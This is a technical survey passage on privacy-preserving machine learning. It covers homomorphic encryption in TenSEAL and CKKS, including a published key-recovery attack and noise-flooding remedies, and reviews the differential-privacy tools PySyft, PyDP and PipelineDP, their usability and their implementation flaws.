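Packing a whole image into one ciphertext explains much of TenSEAL's advantage over HE-Transformer, the slowest framework in the comparison by Haralampieva and colleagues. HE-Transformer uses the layout that CKKSTensor copied, which is efficient only with large batches. CryptoNets, an early system with a similar layout, took 570 seconds and 595.5 MB to classify 8,192 MNIST images at once, or about 0.07 seconds per image. TenSEAL is therefore better suited to a hospital with one scan than to one with thousands. The networks and machines differed, so these comparisons are rough.

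Benaissa and colleagues conclude that their method cannot stack convolutions, which is one of the design's two serious limits. A second convolution would need the output of the first rearranged into new overlapping windows. The client can easily arrange the original input this way before encryption, but the server would have to move individual slots inside a ciphertext. CKKS itself does not prevent stacking. *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision* (2026) includes stacked convolutions, average pooling and colour images in its TenSEAL experiments.

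CKKS also can't compute ReLU exactly. It can only add and multiply, so it can only compute polynomials, and no polynomial has ReLU's sharp corner at zero. A higher-degree polynomial can approximate ReLU more closely over a limited range, but it needs more multiplications and therefore a larger modulus. Squaring needs only one multiplication, so the MNIST network uses it instead of ReLU.

### Splitting the network

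Hall and colleagues tried to reduce the overhead by encrypting less of the computation. In their Syft 0.5 experiment, also on MNIST, the client received the first layers of the model and ran them on the unencrypted image. It then encrypted the intermediate result and sent it to the server, which ran the remaining layers. Because the convolutions ran unencrypted on the client, the model could stack two of them without difficulty.

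In the first version, the client ran two convolutional layers and the server ran two linear layers with a squaring step between them. The encrypted signal was 269.86 KB, and the server took 4.17 seconds. In the second version, the client also ran the first linear layer and the squaring step. This cut the signal to 139.62 KB and the server's time to 97 milliseconds, about 43 times faster. The server no longer had to run the larger linear layer, and fewer multiplications allowed the modulus to shrink from 140 bits to 88.

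The second version reveals more of the company's model, because only the last layer remains secret. That layer is linear, so a client could probably recover it completely by submitting an encrypted list of zeros, then one list for each of the layer's inputs with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, and comparing the results. The server could not detect the attack because it cannot see the encrypted values. To protect its model, the company would have to limit the number of queries or keep more layers secret and accept slower computation.

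### Federated learning and newer libraries

Much recent work with TenSEAL concerns federated learning. The participating sites encrypt their model updates under a common key, the server adds the encrypted updates, and the sites decrypt the total. Addition uses up little of the modulus, so this requires much less computation than running a neural network on encrypted data. In *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning* (2026), encryption increased the time 20 clients took to train a conventional image-recognition network from 206 to 239 minutes, or by 16%.

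*Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) found that encryption in TenSEAL took about 7.3 to 7.4 times as long as decryption. It also found that a slightly smaller modulus does not always make the system faster, because TenSEAL pads primes whose length is not a whole number of bytes, which slows down saving and loading.

*Secure Distributed Learning for CAVs* (2025), a study of federated learning for connected vehicles, chose TenSEAL over SEAL, HElib and PALISADE because it was the easiest to use. The study says TenSEAL chooses encryption parameters automatically, but according to TenSEAL's own page, users have to set the polynomial length, primes and scale themselves. The page refers them to SEAL's documentation to learn how.

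A common key is also risky because if one hospital passes it to the server, the server can read every other hospital's updates. Microsoft advises that HE is "probably not a reasonable solution" when several data owners want to compute together. Multi-key schemes such as xMK-CKKS avoid this risk by requiring every participant to contribute to decryption.

Newer libraries have better support for functions such as ReLU. Concrete-ML, from the company Zama, uses a scheme called TFHE that can evaluate them during bootstrapping. However, it loses precision because it reduces all numbers to integers of eight bits or fewer, according to *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026). *SoK* (2025), a survey of HE for AI, reports that OpenFHE, the successor to PALISADE, can switch a ciphertext from CKKS to a TFHE-like scheme to perform a comparison.

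### What client and server must trust

Encryption keeps the scan secret from the company, but the hospital still has to trust the company to compute the answer correctly. The company could run a cheaper model or return an encrypted random number, and the hospital would have no way to tell. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, suggest using secure enclaves or cryptographic proofs that the computation was done correctly.

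The company takes a risk too, because repeated answers can leak information about its training data. Hall and colleagues trained their model with differential privacy to limit this leakage. The returned ciphertext can also reveal more than the answer, because its noise depends on the server's calculation and the client can examine that noise with its key. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) notes that SEAL does not prevent this leak, but describes practical attacks as limited in its own application.

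### Sharing decrypted results

Li and Micciancio found a more serious weakness, which arises when someone who has seen a CKKS ciphertext also learns its decrypted value. In the earlier example, a server holding the pair (76,440, 41,237) might learn that it decrypts to 1.51. It can then solve 76,440 + 41,237 × s = 151 modulo 100,000, which has only one solution, s = 3. An exact scheme would have rounded the result to 1.5, so the server would not know the noise and could not solve for s.

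The attack on real CKKS uses the same idea with polynomials. Li and Micciancio tested it on SEAL and other major libraries after common calculations such as variances and logistic functions, running it 100 times for each setting. In most settings, the attack recovered the key every time, and each run took between several seconds and a minute. The flaw was in the security definition, which assumed that an eavesdropper would never see a decrypted result; the libraries had implemented CKKS correctly.

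A hospital that keeps its decrypted results private is not exposed to this attack. But suppose several hospitals upload records encrypted under one public key, and a researcher receives only an approved statistic. If the researcher can also obtain the ciphertexts, that one statistic may be enough to recover the key and read every hospital's records. Federated learning has a similar risk if the server that added up the encrypted updates later receives the decrypted model.

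The standard remedy, noise flooding, adds extra random noise to a result before anyone shares it. If each decryption of the same ciphertext adds fresh noise, an attacker can average it out over many requests. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues broke versions that set the noise for the average case instead of the worst case (*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*). According to Bergamaschi and colleagues, adding enough noise to prove security leaves only 8 or 16 bits of precision with reasonable parameters. They examine smaller amounts that may suffice if everyone follows the protocol and the owner changes keys after a set number of decryptions.

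OpenFHE adds noise by default. Its *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* states that this setting can tolerate at least 128 related decryptions, and 10,000 or more in practice, but has no proof of security. A separate two-step mode is meant to provide one.

SEAL appears to rely on warnings instead. Li and Micciancio told the developers of the affected libraries about the attack before publishing, and later confirmed that new versions of HElib and PALISADE resisted it. They did not report the same for SEAL. Microsoft's introduction to SEAL says that most HE schemes give weaker guarantees than ordinary encryption, and refers developers of production software to a separate security document. In version 4.3.3, Microsoft added a warning about another leak to that document. The function that reports how much more noise a ciphertext can absorb may expose the key if an attacker chooses the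 ciphertext.

Noise flooding is not on TenSEAL's feature list either, and TenSEAL uses SEAL for decryption. Its users should therefore assume they have no protection. Unless they add suitable noise themselves, they should keep decrypted results away from anyone who may have seen the ciphertexts.

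## Differential privacy in PySyft, PyDP and PipelineDP

Differential privacy (DP) counters the subtraction attack on the newborn's weight by adding enough random noise to each answer that the result reveals very little about whether any one person's record was in the data.

### The definition and the Laplace mechanism

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's data. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

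Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. A δ above zero allows a small departure from this limit, so data owners choose a tiny value such as one in 100,000.

The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the exact answer. The Laplace mechanism draws noise from a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. The probability density falls by a factor of e each time the distance from the peak increases by the scale. One person can shift the peak of the output's distribution by at most the sensitivity, which is ε times the scale, so the density at any output changes by a factor of at most exp(ε). The standard deviation of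 the noise is √2 times the scale.

Suppose the hospital counts any baby heavier than 6,000 grams as 6,000, which makes the sensitivity of the total weight 6,000 grams. At ε = 1, the noise on the total has a standard deviation of about 8,500 grams. A researcher who subtracts two noisy totals gets the missing baby's 4,350 grams plus an error with a standard deviation of about 12,000 grams. The same noise typically shifts the average weight of 20 babies by about 424 grams, which makes it nearly useless, but shifts the average of 10,000 babies by less than a gram.

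A researcher who repeated the query 100 times and averaged the answers would cut the error tenfold. DP accounts for this by adding up ε over all queries, so ε is 2 for the two totals above and would be 100 for 100 queries. A privacy budget is the highest total ε the data owner will accept.

### PySyft's built-in versions

The 2018 version of PySyft applied DP to training. At each step, it took a random batch of records and calculated the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights. It clipped the gradient to a maximum length, which limits the sensitivity, and added noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Ryffel and colleagues wrote the code for these steps but reused an existing "privacy accountant", which gives a tighter bound on the total ε than adding up the ε of each step. The machine that held the data added the noise before sending anything, so the model's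 owner never saw the exact gradients.

The method was tested on the Boston house prices dataset and the Pima diabetes dataset, which has 768 rows. All the private runs used δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Boston, mean squared error | Pima, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.4 | 60.6% |
| 1 | 29.2 | 64.2% |
| 2 | 28.5 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 28.6 | 67.1% |
| No privacy | 23.7 | 70.3% |

About 65% of the people in the Pima dataset do not have diabetes, so a program that always answered "no" would be at least as accurate as the two most private models. With so few records, the noise obscured most of what the model could have learned.

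Time per batch on the Boston data rose from 19.8 to 30.0 milliseconds, or about 50%. Training also needed more batches, because clipping shrank the useful updates and the noise changed their direction. Raising the clipping limit would allow larger updates but require more noise. The stated ε is also open to question, because the privacy accountant assumes that each batch is a random sample of all the data, whereas PySyft picked one machine at random and sampled only from its records. The paper does not explain how the accounting allowed for this.

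PySyft 0.6, released in 2021, applied DP to ordinary queries. The data owner gave each data scientist a privacy budget, and the data scientist called `publish(sigma=...)` to get a result without waiting for approval. A larger sigma added more noise and used less of the budget. If a query would exceed the budget, PySyft stayed within it by removing some people from the calculation and adding noise to the rest. The result would be biased if the people removed differed from those who remained.

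OpenMined tested this design with users in November 2021. *Conducting a Differential Privacy User Study*, an account by its product lead at the time, reports that all the participants had data science experience but rated their own knowledge of privacy at 2 out of 5 on average. They worked through notebooks that asked them to assign or request suitable budgets. They could call the functions but struggled to understand the information about the data that DP requires, and struggled even more to choose a budget. The word "budget" misled some of them into thinking that it could be topped up after they had used it up, but nobody can take back information once it is out. The account doesn't give the number of participants.

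The study also found that the design was flawed because data scientists had to decide how much ε to request without seeing the data, while only the data owner knew enough to weigh privacy against accuracy. OpenMined chose to focus on tools for data owners and considered letting them set limits for a whole dataset in advance.

### The OpenDP tutorial

By January 2025 PySyft no longer had built-in differential privacy. OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft* tells users to call an outside library from the code they submit for review, and lists OpenDP, IBM's Diffprivlib and TensorFlow Privacy among the options. Data scientists and data owners have to track the privacy budget themselves.

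The tutorial uses OpenDP to protect a model that predicts people's screen time. It adds Laplace noise to each person's age with ε = 0.9 and a sensitivity of 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.6 years. But a sensitivity of 1 is correct only if two people's ages can differ by no more than one year. For people aged 20 and 70, the real ε is 50 × 0.9 = 45, which gives practically no protection. Protecting ages across a 60-year range at ε = 0.9 would require noise with a standard deviation of 94 years, which would make the individual ages useless.

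The example has three further problems. The table has a row for each person on each day, and the code draws new noise for every row, so averaging one person's noisy ages over 20 days would leave an error of only about four months. The code also returns the trained model and its error scores without noise. The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can store exact screen times from the training data. Finally, the code adds noise to each prediction separately, although one person's data can influence many predictions through the model.

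A data owner who reviewed this program would see a respected library, an ε below 1 and a comment explaining the sensitivity. To find the mistakes, the owner would have to know what sensitivity means and check every value the program returns. Code review therefore requires the expertise in DP that the users of PySyft 0.6 lacked.

### PyDP

OpenMined also developed differential privacy tools outside PySyft. In 2020 it created PyDP, which lets Python programs call Google's C++ library for differentially private counts, sums, averages and similar statistics.

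OpenMined's *Differential Privacy using PyDP* demonstrates differential privacy on 5,000 sales records. The exact total is $636,594.59, and removing a customer called Osbourne lowers it by the $31.94 he spent. The tutorial then calculates both totals with PyDP at ε = 1.5, assuming every purchase is between $5 and $250. The private totals are $636,723.61 and $636,659.17, which differ by $64.44.

OpenMined concludes that the attack failed because the difference between the totals is no longer $31.94. A single wrong answer is weak evidence, but the size of the noise supports the conclusion. Each total has a sensitivity of 250 and noise with a standard deviation of about $236. The noise in the difference therefore has a standard deviation of about $333, far more than Osbourne spent. The first total was still accurate to about 0.02%. However, publishing both totals uses ε = 3 of the privacy budget,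 and the calculation assumes that Osbourne has only one row.

PyDP does not check that assumption. Google's description of its libraries, copied in August 2025 on Ecosyste.ms' *Google's differential privacy libraries* page, says the C++ code neither verifies nor enforces the limit on rows per person. If Osbourne had made ten purchases, the real ε for each total would be 15. OpenMined's *Announcing PipelineDP* says that PyDP also left users to track the budget and calculate sensitivities, and presents PipelineDP as the remedy.

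### How PipelineDP works

PipelineDP is a Python framework that OpenMined and Google built together. Guevara (2022) announced it for Google, after a year of joint work, in *Expanding access to Differential Privacy to create a safer online ecosystem*. PipelineDP runs on Apache Beam and Apache Spark, two systems for processing data too large for one machine. It can also run locally for small datasets. One component contains all the differential privacy logic, and another translates basic operations such as filtering and joining for each system.

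Suppose a group of hospitals wants to publish the number of visits to each of its clinics. The analyst first specifies in PipelineDP which column identifies the person (the privacy identifier), here the patient's number, and which column defines the groups (the partitions), here the clinic.

PipelineDP then limits how much each person can contribute. Guevara, Doroshenko and Sushko (2022), in *Expanding differentially private solutions*, limit each person to three partitions and two records in each. If each clinic is a partition, a patient who went to five clinics counts at only three of them, and at most twice at each. OpenMined's *A gentle introduction for applying Differential Privacy with PipelineDP* explains that when someone exceeds the partition limit, the software chooses at random which contributions to keep. For sums and averages, the analyst also sets a minimum and maximum value,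 and PipelineDP changes any value outside that range to the nearer of the two.

One patient can now change the counts by 3 × 2 = 6 in total, so the sensitivity is 6. If the counts use all of ε = 1, the Laplace noise at every clinic has a scale of 6 and a standard deviation of about 8.5 visits.

The limits also bias counts downward. If a clinic has 100 patients, of whom 80 came twice and 20 came ten times, there were 360 visits, but with a limit of two visits each, PipelineDP counts 200. The error of 160 is much larger than the noise. Raising the limit to ten removes the bias at this clinic but increases the sensitivity to 30 and the noise to about 42 visits. That would be worthwhile here, but an analyst has to know roughly how often people visit before choosing a limit.

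### Which groups to publish

The list of clinics can itself reveal information. If a clinic for a rare disease had one patient, its appearance in the results would show that this patient was in the data. PipelineDP therefore publishes a group only if enough people belong to it, and makes the decision in a differentially private way.

A simple method adds Laplace noise to the number of people in each group and publishes the group if the result exceeds a threshold. With ε = 1, δ = 1/100,000 and each person in only one group, the threshold is about 12. A group with one member has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing, which is the chance that δ allows. A clinic with five patients would appear about once in 1,800 runs, so the statistics would almost always omit small clinics and the patients who depend on them. In Google's tutorial *Compute private statistics with PipelineDP*, which uses the example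 of an online clothes shop, this step removes all the visitors who looked at socks first.

Analysts can avoid the loss by supplying a list of groups that does not come from the private data, such as a public directory of clinics. PipelineDP then reports every group on the list and adds roughly half as much noise, because it uses none of the privacy budget to choose groups. Empty groups get noise too, so a clinic that nobody visited may appear to have had a few patients. Some results may be negative, and analysts can safely replace those with zero, because changing a private result without looking at the data again reveals nothing more.

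### Budgets and what PipelineDP leaves to others

In PipelineDP, the analyst sets a total ε and δ for the whole job and can give each statistic a share. In Google's tutorial, the total value of sales gets one third of the budget, while the number of visitors and the share who bought something split the other two thirds. PipelineDP calculates the noise only after the analyst has declared every statistic. Running the same job twice uses twice the budget.

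PipelineDP keeps no record of earlier runs, however. Guevara and colleagues state that it manages a budget for each pipeline but does not enforce one for each analyst or dataset, and does not control access to the data. If five researchers each run a job at ε = 1 on the same patients, the total ε for those patients is 5, and the hospital has to track that itself. Garrido, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Lessons Learned* that most of the DP tools they surveyed just counted the budget spent, and only a few blocked further queries once it ran out.

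PipelineDP also uses the central form of DP, in which one trusted organisation holds all the raw data and adds the noise at the end. This form protects patients' privacy from people who read the statistics, but not from the hospital's staff or a thief who breaks into its servers.

The guarantee also depends on choosing the right privacy identifier. Google Cloud's *Extend differential privacy* shows how to run PipelineDP inside BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, on public records of Chicago taxi trips. The example calculates the number of trips and the tips for each taxi, but uses the trip as the privacy identifier. The noise therefore hides a single trip, but the results would reveal almost exactly the total tips of a driver who made thousands of trips. The example's ε of 10 is also very high. This does no harm with public data, but a company that copied the code for its own records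 would get much less privacy than it might expect.

### Experimental or ready for production?

OpenMined and Google describe PipelineDP's readiness differently. PipelineDP's *Overview* calls it experimental and advises against using it in production because it has not been thoroughly tested. It lists rigorous statistical tests of the DP guarantee as future work. A November 2025 copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms carries the same warning, although developers had changed the code that month.

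Google's description from August 2025 lists PipelineDP among the tools suitable for production. An earlier version gave that rating only to Google's basic libraries and to Privacy on Beam, a similar framework for the Go language. Google may have more confidence in PipelineDP than OpenMined did when it wrote its older text, but neither page reports tests that would show whether the software is ready for production. Google still does not list PyDP as ready.

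Google has since extended the design to Java and related languages. Guevara (2024), in *Sharing our latest differential privacy milestones and advancements*, introduced this version, PipelineDP4j, as an evolution of the work with OpenMined. It automates the same steps and now supports both Beam and Spark. Google released it together with DP-Auditorium, a library that checks for violations of a DP guarantee by running a mechanism many times and examining its outputs.

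### Can analysts use these tools correctly?

In *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners* (2024), Ngong, Stenger and colleagues gave 24 people in the United States an hour to calculate three differentially private statistics about visits to a restaurant. Six people used each of four tools. Half already understood differential privacy well.

All six PipelineDP users finished the first task, and most of their completed solutions were correct. They got stuck 54 times and recovered 38 times. One participant used the wrong data type for the days of the week and mistook the resulting table of zeros for a very noisy result. Others could not tell how much of their privacy budget they had used. The users gave PipelineDP an average of 54.5 out of 100 on a standard usability scale.

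Diffprivlib scored highest, at 63.9, and all six of its users finished every task. But they all broke the DP guarantee in the second and third tasks by setting the sensitivity wrongly, and the software did not warn them. None of the OpenDP users finished those two tasks, although every answer they completed was correct. The groups were too small for a precise ranking, but the Diffprivlib results show that people can find a tool easy to use and still get no valid protection from it. Their mistake resembles the one in OpenMined's tutorial.

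*Usability Issues in Differential Privacy Libraries* (Mahankali and Hallett, 2026) studied 2,021 problems that developers reported on GitHub between 2020 and March 2025. Incorrect use of a library's functions was the largest category, at 31.5%. PySyft accounted for 1,387 of the reports and PyDP for 99. The PySyft figures are weak evidence about DP in particular, since PySyft does much else and only three of its reports concerned the choice of privacy parameters. Mahankali and Hallett warn that people rarely ask such conceptual questions on GitHub.

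### Flaws in the underlying libraries

Even when an analyst sets every parameter correctly, the privacy guarantee depends on the library's arithmetic. Computers store decimals with limited precision, and in 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that this can defeat the Laplace mechanism. With ordinary methods of generating noise, some outputs are possible for one true answer and impossible for another, so the last digits of a noisy result can reveal the true answer. Google's libraries generate noise with a method designed to prevent this. OpenMined's OpenDP tutorial offers an alternative source of noise, the general-purpose mathematics library NumPy, which lacks this protection.

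Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found a different problem in essentially all the DP libraries. Rounding can make the sensitivity of a sum much larger than its theoretical value. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might add one hundred 10s and one hundred 4s. It gets 1,400 if it adds the 4s first, but only 1,000 if it adds the 10s first, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time it adds a 4. One person's record should change this sum by at most 10, but a record that changed the order of the rows could change it by about 400, and noise scaled for a change of 10 would be far too small to hide that.

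Real computers keep many more digits, so an attacker usually needs some control over the data or its order. Sums of whole numbers avoid the rounding problem, and Google says the integer versions in its libraries are not vulnerable to the published attacks. In August 2025, Google still listed the decimal versions as vulnerable, and PyDP's sales example uses the decimal version. PipelineDP takes its noise from PyDP and has the same stated attack model as Google's library, so its decimal sums probably need the same caution.

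Google's *Fix sensitivity calculation in C++* (2022) corrected an error in the private average of integers. The code rounded the sensitivity down when the difference between the highest and lowest allowed values was odd. With limits of 0 and 5, for example, it would have used 2 instead of 2.5, making the real ε 25% higher than stated. PyDP runs the same C++ code, so its users would have needed a new PyDP release to get the correction.
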